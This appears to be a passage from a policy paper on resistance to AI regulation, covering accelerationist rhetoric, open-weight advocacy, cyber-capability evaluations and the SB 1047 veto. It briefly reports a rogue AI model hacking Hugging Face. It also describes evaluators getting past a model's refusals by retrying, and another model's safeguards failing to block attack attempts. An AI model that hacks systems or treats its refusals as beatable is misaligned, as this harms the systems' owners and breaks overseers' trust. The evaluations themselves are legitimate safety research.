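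In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up had become one of three main debates about the technology. They also mention an earlier study that treated effective accelerationism as one of four narratives in AI news. The idea had therefore spread well beyond its first readers, but studies of public debate can't show whether any official acted on it either.

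### The Action Plan consultation

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, though it had already set some of the plan's aims. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the plan was meant to sustain American "dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. When the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses in April, it repeated that America "is, and must remain, the global leader in AI technology".

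Companies wrote with the administration in mind. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in its 15-page submission. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) quotes OpenAI as agreeing with the administration that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for". A company that repeats the government's phrases may be trying to persuade it or only to please it, so similar wording in a submission and the final plan is weak evidence that the company influenced the plan.

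The companies did not oppose every restriction. Just Security lists export controls, energy, copyright and federal preemption of state AI laws among the themes that many submissions shared. Export controls are strict, but they mostly constrain foreign rivals.

### Overregulation, state laws and existing law

Google said in a submission quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Google was writing about foreign governments, but the same reasoning would apply in the United States. It focuses on the burden of a rule rather than on what a model might do.

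Rules can be expensive and poorly targeted. Abiri, who favours regulation, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. AI also changes faster than banking. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a fixed threshold for "frontier" models will cover ever smaller companies as the technology advances. He adds that many existing thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

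These are arguments for better rules, and Abiri replies that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. The median review time for new drugs in the US fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. But the first of those reforms made drug companies pay fees towards reviews, so the example mainly shows that a slow regulator can become a faster one. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said that clear regulation was the main catalyst for growth, but they were talking about digital assets, not AI. His evidence does refute the claim that every rule is a serious burden. A duty to publish a safety plan would probably cost a frontier company very little, whereas a licensing system could delay it by months.

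Opponents of state AI laws often present the problem as inconsistency between the laws rather than risk from AI. OpenAI wrote that a "patchwork" of rules "risks bogging down innovation". There is also a democratic objection to a patchwork. Companies sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who had no vote there. This is a reason to have one national standard, which could be strict. OpenAI instead proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government. Replacing state laws with that framework would remove both the inconsistency and the obligations. In the terms used earlier, this looks like a defensive concession, although OpenAI may also have thought that cooperation would work better than compulsion.

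Other opponents say no new law is necessary because most harmful uses of AI are "already illegal", the phrase Ball uses to introduce the argument. Fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal uses a chatbot. Special laws for each technology also tend to add paperwork for honest companies, which were complying anyway. The argument works well for many everyday harms.

Ball, who himself opposes heavy regulation, gives a good reply to the argument that the law should deal only with users. He imagines an AI system that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under such a law, the police have to pursue 10,000 cases, while the developer, who could have prevented most of the frauds, has little or no duty to act. The argument is even weaker for catastrophes, because punishment after an engineered pandemic would come far too late.

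### Delay as a cost in lives

"Any deceleration of AI will cost lives", Andreessen wrote in the manifesto, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The word "murder" is excessive, since a legislator who asks for a safety test doesn't intend anyone's death. But the underlying point is serious, because regulators are likely to give too little weight to patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year sooner. Nobody can name those patients, whereas people notice the victims of an accident.

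The same arithmetic can favour delay once it includes the lives a safety rule might save, which Andreessen's slogan leaves out. Suppose AI-designed medicines would save 100,000 lives a year and a safety rule would delay them by six months. The delay would lead to 50,000 deaths. If the rule also cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 100,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, and different guesses could reverse the result.

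What a rule delays also matters. A test for whether a new general-purpose model can help someone build a biological weapon need not delay a program that reads X-rays. A disaster could also slow AI far more than a safety rule would. Accidents did much to turn the public against nuclear power, which Kratsios cited in New Delhi as a warning against fear.

### The race with China

OpenAI warned in its submission of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to outrace it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Both present falling behind China as the danger. The argument is most persuasive when a limit would bind only Americans. If China built the dangerous systems anyway, the world would be no safer, and the most capable AI would belong to a government that answers to no independent courts or press.

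Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

1. Deregulation can produce a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
3. The security gained by being first exceeds the new dangers from moving fast with few safeguards.

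Against the first, Abiri cites figures on how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes China's progress, despite the US having about ten times as much AI computing power, to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

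The figures probably overstate how close the two countries were. When the best models get most of a test's questions right, their scores bunch together even if their abilities differ. A short lead might also be enough, if the leader could use its AI to develop the next generation faster. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if being ahead by even a year brought decisive advantages.

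Rapid diffusion is also a problem for his own side. If a Chinese company can match an American model within months, an American safety rule will delay a dangerous capability by only about that long, unless China adopts a similar rule. So his evidence weakens the case for racing and strengthens the case for international agreements, but it gives less support to purely national limits.

The second assumption, which opponents often make, is that China doesn't restrain its own developers. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, and Abiri reports that they delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. Elsewhere he says that most leading Chinese models cleared the filing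 process within weeks. The two claims may describe different periods, but the first shows that safety reviews can cause real delay. China's rules also enforce "core socialist values", so they differ from the limits that Western campaigners want.

Abiri responds to the third assumption by arguing that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually encourages companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. He is most convincing about measures that hardly slow AI development. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences without delaying AI developers.

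Abiri shows that those who would give up safety rules to win the AI race have not proved their case, which is a narrower result than his claim that deregulation "guarantees collective vulnerability". He also overstates how much deregulation many who talk about the race want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Talk of an AI race does not always help opponents of limits. Anthropic's submission supported American "dominance" in AI but also asked for federal agencies that could "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". Abiri thinks the idea of an arms race has held back regulation in the United States, but he mostly shows that politicians and companies repeat it. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the US would lose to China without it, but the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously.

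### Baptists, bootleggers and regulatory capture

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle about bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers did because they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

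Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the body meant to regulate it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". It says AI is especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It adds that the risk of capture doesn't make all regulation futile.

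Like Vance's warning in Paris about companies that ask for regulation, the theory offers little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it is more useful for judging the details of a rule. A costly licence for every developer would protect large companies, whereas a duty that applies only above a very high computing threshold would apply to those companies first and exempt start-ups, at least for some years. Captured regulators can also be too lenient. Ball, who takes capture seriously, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

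Ball's case against a central AI regulator is more careful than Andreessen's. He wrote it as a fellow at several policy organisations, shortly before he joined the White House to work on AI policy. He accepts that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that a free society may guard against it, but he has five main objections to giving that job to a single government agency.

- Regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge and tend to defer to them, even without any corruption.
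- An agency with broad powers would become a target for everyone whose income AI threatens. Doctors, lawyers or teachers could press it to require a licensed human to check every AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.
- Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and a regulator of AI would need to use AI well.
- Congress may not pay for the work. The agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, but Ball says it lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems.
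- Companies may not share sensitive safety information with a body that could use it against them.

Ball proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. A certified developer would gain protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. Ball is a competitor entrepreneur, not an antipreneur, because he wants a new standard of care, though a different one from the standard most safety campaigners want.

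His second reason is probably the most original. It is a strong objection to an agency with power over all uses of AI, but a weaker one to a small agency that deals only with catastrophic risk, which would have no authority to protect lawyers from chatbots. Ball also admits that the American and British AI safety institutes hired capable experts, which suggests that governments can do some of this work.

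*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which inspired part of Ball's proposal for private certifiers, warns that private regulators could collude with the companies that pay them. It also says that the government would need robust funding to oversee the regulators, so an unwilling Congress could undermine this system too. However, the government would have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Voluntary participation is harder to defend, because a reckless developer could refuse to join and would then face lawsuits only after causing harm.

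### What systematic text studies found

A few quotations can't show how common an argument is, so researchers have analysed large collections of documents. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied all 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to give every comment two labels from a list of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

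Researchers found that frontier AI companies, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to be accelerationist, while older business technology companies more often stressed responsible AI. Hardly any companies advocated safety in the sense of preventing long-term or catastrophic harm, though Anthropic was a notable exception. The industry generally wanted light regulation but disagreed about much else.

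The method has weaknesses. In an initial check, Gemini and an OpenAI model chose the same worldview about 85 percent of the time, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Some categories overlap, since the instructions list "compete with China" as an accelerationist phrase and "global technology race" as a hawkish one. The "civil society" group also includes trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase, which makes the contrast with industry hard to interpret. More seriously, Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 comments for lacking useful policy input, including one that said AI "has no place in the future of America", which is a fairly clear position on AI policy. Leaving out such comments could make the public look more favourable to AI than it was.

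*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the letters with the finished plan using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals worried most about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This fits the view that companies influenced the plan, but the administration had announced similar priorities before anyone wrote in, so the comparison doesn't show whether the letters changed its mind.

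Text studies of other settings have the same limit. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Leach coded the statements made at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, looking particularly for industry-dominated accounts of the public interest. This method can find such accounts and show how witnesses used them, but it can't establish how a senator would have voted without hearing them.

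*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence commenters gave to regulators. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI consultations and proposed rules, and analysed the 2,664 that remained after they removed short and duplicate comments. They used a language model to extract citations and checked its performance against more than 100 documents they had annotated by hand.

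Businesses gave the fewest citations of any kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little sign in public comments alone that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which was surprising because critics often fear this. However, trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their trade associations.

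About half of businesses' comments cited their own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 commenters of several kinds, including universities and civil society groups, produced 55 percent of all the self-citations. A submission with few citations can still be correct. Companies also have other ways to reach officials, such as private meetings.

Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any of this evidence affected regulators, partly because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. The research they cite on other federal rules is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by a change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect a rule from a legal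 challenge, so an official reply that quotes an opponent's argument doesn't show that the argument influenced the rule.

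## Open-weight advocates and the evidence on risk

Opponents can use the arguments about overregulation and China against almost any limit on AI. Open-weight advocates complain more specifically that many proposed limits assume a developer keeps control of its model after release, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. An open developer may therefore be unable to follow a rule that a closed company could follow at some expense.

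### Why published weights are hard to regulate

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got round the refusal without retraining the model, by trying a few more times.

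Releasing a model's weights affects some limits much more than others. An open developer can publish a safety plan or test a model before release as easily as a closed one. But it can't report incidents it never hears about, suspend a model after an accident, or honestly promise that no modified version will do harm. Testing before release also matters more for an open model, because testers have to consider how others could modify it, and nobody can undo the release if they miss something.

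### The case for openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) brought together more than 1,800 signatories who disagree about much else. They include Yann LeCun, then at Meta, several people from the French developer Mistral, and a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Two prominent critics of the industry, Amba Kak of AI Now and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, also signed. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but said that closed ones do too, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They wanted independent researchers to have access and new companies to face lower barriers, and they feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

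The argument about scrutiny comes from open-source software, where many people can read the code, find bugs and distribute fixes. It applies only partly to AI. Nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads code, and a developer can't make users replace a faulty copy. But researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they can't learn by chatting with it, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

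The competition argument has better evidence. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host an open model, so hosts undercut one another and push prices towards the cost of computing. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a congressional report of November 2026 which found that American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. Airbnb told the investigators that it also valued being able to adapt an open model to its needs.

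Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies most on the argument about dispersed power. In 2024 he argued that wide access would let larger actors keep smaller bad ones in check, and he developed the idea in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same applies to hacking, because widely available AI would also help people repair their systems.

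The comparison works when a defender with the same tool can cancel out the attacker's advantage. It works badly for pathogens, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a virus. Zuckerberg is more tentative about biology, where he says there are few precedents. His general answer to misuse is that the police and armed forces will have more computing power than criminals, and in some cases better models. That may be true, but his safety argument then depends on governments being more powerful than individuals, and his essay mostly warns against that imbalance.

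Zuckerberg also presents a choice between superintelligence for a few and superintelligence for everyone. Fortune (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to pause advanced AI and favour tools that people can control. On that view, nobody should build superintelligence, whether for a few people or for everyone.

Zuckerberg has a good recent example from cybersecurity. In July 2026, a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted with him in The Next Web's *Open-weight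 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Closed companies could also give vetted defenders fuller access without publishing weights, but defenders would need that access before an attack began.

### The marginal-risk test

In August 2024, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote to the sponsor of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They objected most strongly to holding developers responsible for what other people do with a model. They wrote that the developer of a word processor can't provide assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note (Mozilla, 2024).

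This is an easy case, because a word processor hardly helps a kidnapper who can write a ransom note by hand. Whether the comparison applies to an AI model depends on how much the model adds to what people can already do. Researchers call this its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Some harm is expected even if the weights aren't published, because criminals would still have search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open models, and closed models whose safeguards they might evade.

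Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without a new open model and 110 with it. If defenders could use the same model to prevent six attacks a year, its release would add four. Blaming the model for all 104 would exaggerate its danger, but the fact that most of them would have happened anyway would not justify the other four.

In 2024 the test favoured openness. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. There was also little evidence that open models added much to existing dangers. In March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the US government to use "great caution" before regulating the publication of models. The Commerce Department, which had asked for comments on the subject, recommended in July that the government monitor open models rather than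 restrict them. These judgments were reasonable for the models of 2024, but they can't settle what to do about later ones.

The test also has a weakness when releases follow each other quickly. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, an American company adds almost no danger by publishing its own. And if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, each could pass while the total danger grows a great deal. A regulator could avoid this by comparing all models with what was available on a fixed date, but it would then sometimes block a release that adds no danger.

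### How far open models lag

Two organisations have measured the lag between open and closed models, which is part of what the test needs. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and its *Open-weight models* collects the findings. Epoch also has an index for hacking, and AISI runs its own hacking tests.

| Published | What the researchers measured | Lag of the leading open models |
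|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch) | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch) | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | Simulated attacks on a network (AISI) | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability (Epoch) | 6 to 7 months |

In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at eight points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind. AISI thought they were catching up on hacking, because it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

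AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far in this test as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results may exaggerate what any of these models could do to a well-protected company.

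A lag of this kind measures how long open models took to reach an older level, which doesn't show how soon they will reach the current one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. AISI likewise warned that its results don't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

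A stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared in July. The British institute and its American counterpart tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block attempts to use it for attacks.

However, a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This comes closer to measuring marginal risk than open models' lag behind the frontier does, though a full measurement would also need to show what attackers could have done for $1,000 without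 an open model.

### What a four-month lag means for a rule on closed models

In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for companies to submit some models for government testing before release. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open models.

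Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that can break into corporate networks, and monitors its use to catch misuse. If open models trail by four months, anyone can download a similar model in May and remove its safeguards. The ability still spreads, but the delay gives defenders four months to repair their systems. How much that helps depends on the system. A browser company can update most of its users within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may need years.

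The testing can use up some of this time. If it delays the closed model by six weeks and open developers keep to their own schedules, the lag between the two releases shrinks from about 17 weeks to 11. Defenders needn't lose those six weeks if the government gives them early access to what the testers find. Open developers may also fall behind schedule, since some reportedly train their models on the outputs of closed ones (distillation) and would have to wait for those outputs.

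A reasonable defence of the exemption is that open models trail closed ones on hacking, so few would count as state of the art even if the framework covered them. But the state of the art keeps advancing, so an open model could reach in autumn the level that led officials to test closed models in spring and still escape testing. A fixed standard, such as success at a particular set of simulated attacks, would apply whenever an open model reached it.

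Even a fixed standard in American law would miss the leading open models if it applied only to American developers, because those models are Chinese. The US could restrict who hosts or uses them at home, but a criminal renting servers abroad would ignore the restrictions. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. The Straits Times reports in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that American officials have considered a much milder measure, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

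A short lag between closed and open models therefore supports part of each side's case. Open-weight advocates can argue that restricting closed models has little lasting effect, and supporters of limits can reply that open models need rules too. A rule on closed models alone gives people more time, which helps only if they use it.

It isn't clear that advocates won the exemption. Zuckerberg's essay appeared on 10 August, six days after the press reported the framework, so it can't have been the cause. He had made a similar case in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, according to The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals*, but that was very late to change a document officials were about to finish. Private lobbying might have mattered more. Rivalry with China is at least as plausible an explanation. In August, 60 percent of American requests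 on OpenRouter, measured by the amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and the congressional report later recommended that the US build up its own. Still, the administration's support for open models has limits. It left them off a list of 15 critical technologies that includes crypto (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

### Which advocates are antipreneurs?

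Signing the 2023 statement doesn't make someone an antipreneur. The statement opposes no particular bill, and its signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release open models.

The three organisations that wrote about SB 1047 are creative resisters. They opposed the bill but asked for a clearer definition of the "reasonable assurance" that developers would have to give, limits on a new regulator's discretion, and duties in proportion to what each developer could control. They also praised its plan for public computing resources. Mozilla's president had earlier told the US Senate that Mozilla wanted binding rules to be part of the response to AI, and Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* explicitly rejects self-regulation.

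A week after the letter, legislators amended the bill to replace the phrase "reasonable assurance" and drop the proposed regulator, yet Mozilla still warned the governor of "serious harms" to open source. An antipreneur would also keep objecting after such concessions. But the amendments only partly dealt with open developers' most important objection, which concerned responsibility for modified models.

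The Manhattan Institute's proposal accepts a direct limit on release, which makes the institute a competitor entrepreneur. Leading companies would get an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Meta comes closest to opposing any mandatory limit on release. Zuckerberg defends the status quo when he warns that restricting what individuals can access leads to centralisation, and when he opposes cutting off foreign open models. He also wants companies to share unfinished models with the government, and he promised that Meta's independent directors would approve its criteria for safe release. These could be sincere improvements or defensive concessions, but neither would let anyone outside the company stop a release. He isn't an antipreneur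 on training data, because he asks the US to loosen existing restrictions rather than keep them.

Meta has a clear commercial interest in open weights. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Meta's commitment to openness has varied with its fortunes. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). After its open Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta changed strategy, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without the weights. By August it had published a small open model and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Safety concerns can't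 easily explain this sequence, since Meta now plans to publish a more capable model than the one it held back.

An actor's motive can help predict how long it will resist limits, though it doesn't determine whether the actor is an antipreneur. Meta might lose interest in openness if it took the lead in AI, whereas EleutherAI has no such lead to protect. Closed companies have an incentive to support a ban on publishing capable weights, because it would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

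## Case studies of contested AI bills

California legislators amended SB 1047 in August 2024, partly to satisfy open-weight developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks later. Opponents had asked for changes and then for a veto, but Newsom might have vetoed it even if they had not asked. Bills are better documented than summits, so researchers can sometimes reconstruct such a decision and check which explanation fits.

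### Process tracing

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to test whether opposition caused a contested bill's outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, which helps to decide between explanations. Researchers ask what they would expect to find if opposition had caused the outcome, and what they would expect if it hadn't. A finding that is equally likely either way is useless. For example, CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom after the veto, but it would have thanked him whatever his reasons were.

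Collier sorts evidence into four tests:

- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Google's founders were on the guest list for Newsom's wedding in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).
- A hoop test is one that an explanation has to pass to survive. If legislators changed a clause before anyone objected to it, objections can't explain the change. Passing the test shows only that they could.
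- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, though failing to find one proves little. An example would be a note in which a governor tells an aide that he vetoed a bill because a donor asked him to.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Such evidence is rare in politics.

In a note added in 2019, Collier recommends newer methods that replace these categories with probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that lobbying caused a veto, and then learns that the governor met a lobbyist. If such meetings precede 90 percent of vetoes caused by lobbying and 60 percent of other vetoes, the chance that lobbying was the cause rises only from 50 to 60 percent. The meeting is weak evidence because governors meet lobbyists about most major bills.

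The note also points out that rival explanations can be true together. For example, a lobbyist might succeed by giving a governor an argument that the governor then sincerely believes.

Researchers also need to know how often bills fail without organised opposition, because most AI bills fail. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

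### SB 1047 and the threat of jail

California State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Its final text centres on "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year.

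The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Opposition grew much louder over the summer. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Meta, Google and OpenAI also objected, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk and more than a hundred Hollywood stars supported the bill (Fortune, 2024), so both sides included people from inside and outside the technology industry.

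The best-known claim against the bill was that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It came from a letter organised by Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the letter and Wiener's reply that the claim was "categorically false".

The claim had a basis, because the bill at the time required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a Californian court can convict someone of perjury only for wilfully stating something they know to be false, so a developer could not have been convicted for an honest mistake in a safety plan. Still, an ambitious prosecutor might have used the clause to harass a company.

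Opponents also said developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Critics who said the bill applied to ordinary start-ups overlooked its cost threshold.

Other criticisms were sound. Under the May version, someone could modify another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The shutdown clause was also unclear about whether a developer had to be able to switch off a model it had published and no longer controlled.

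### The August amendments

Wiener accepted major changes on 15 August, which Nathan Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that supported the bill. The changes removed the penalty of perjury, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and moved the planned regulator's main tasks to an existing agency. Most importantly, the state could now seek civil penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk, whereas under the earlier text it could have penalised a company for careless practices before anything went wrong.

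The amendments also made some duties stricter. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which the earlier bill had required them to send only to the regulator. Auditors who knowingly made false statements would have faced penalties.

There is strong evidence, about as direct as public documents provide, that outside pressure weakened the text. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Brookings reports that Anthropic had requested the limit on early enforcement, which was in the amendments three weeks later. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said the benefits now probably outweighed the costs.

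But Anthropic was a creative resister, since it accepted the need for some kind of law and warmed to the bill after getting part of what it wanted. Other opponents were less flexible. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but said that the bill's "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto. The sponsors' concessions had divided the bill's critics without satisfying the most determined ones. The sponsors also had another reason to make them, since the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes would weaken the bill but help it pass the Assembly.

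The misleading claims may also have contributed. Brookings thinks the exaggerated talk of guarantees probably helped get the "reasonable assurance" standard removed. It expects this change to make safety work less rigorous and the law more predictable. Opponents probably gained less from the jail claim, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions. However, he disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it, and said the state couldn't wait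 for a major catastrophe before acting.

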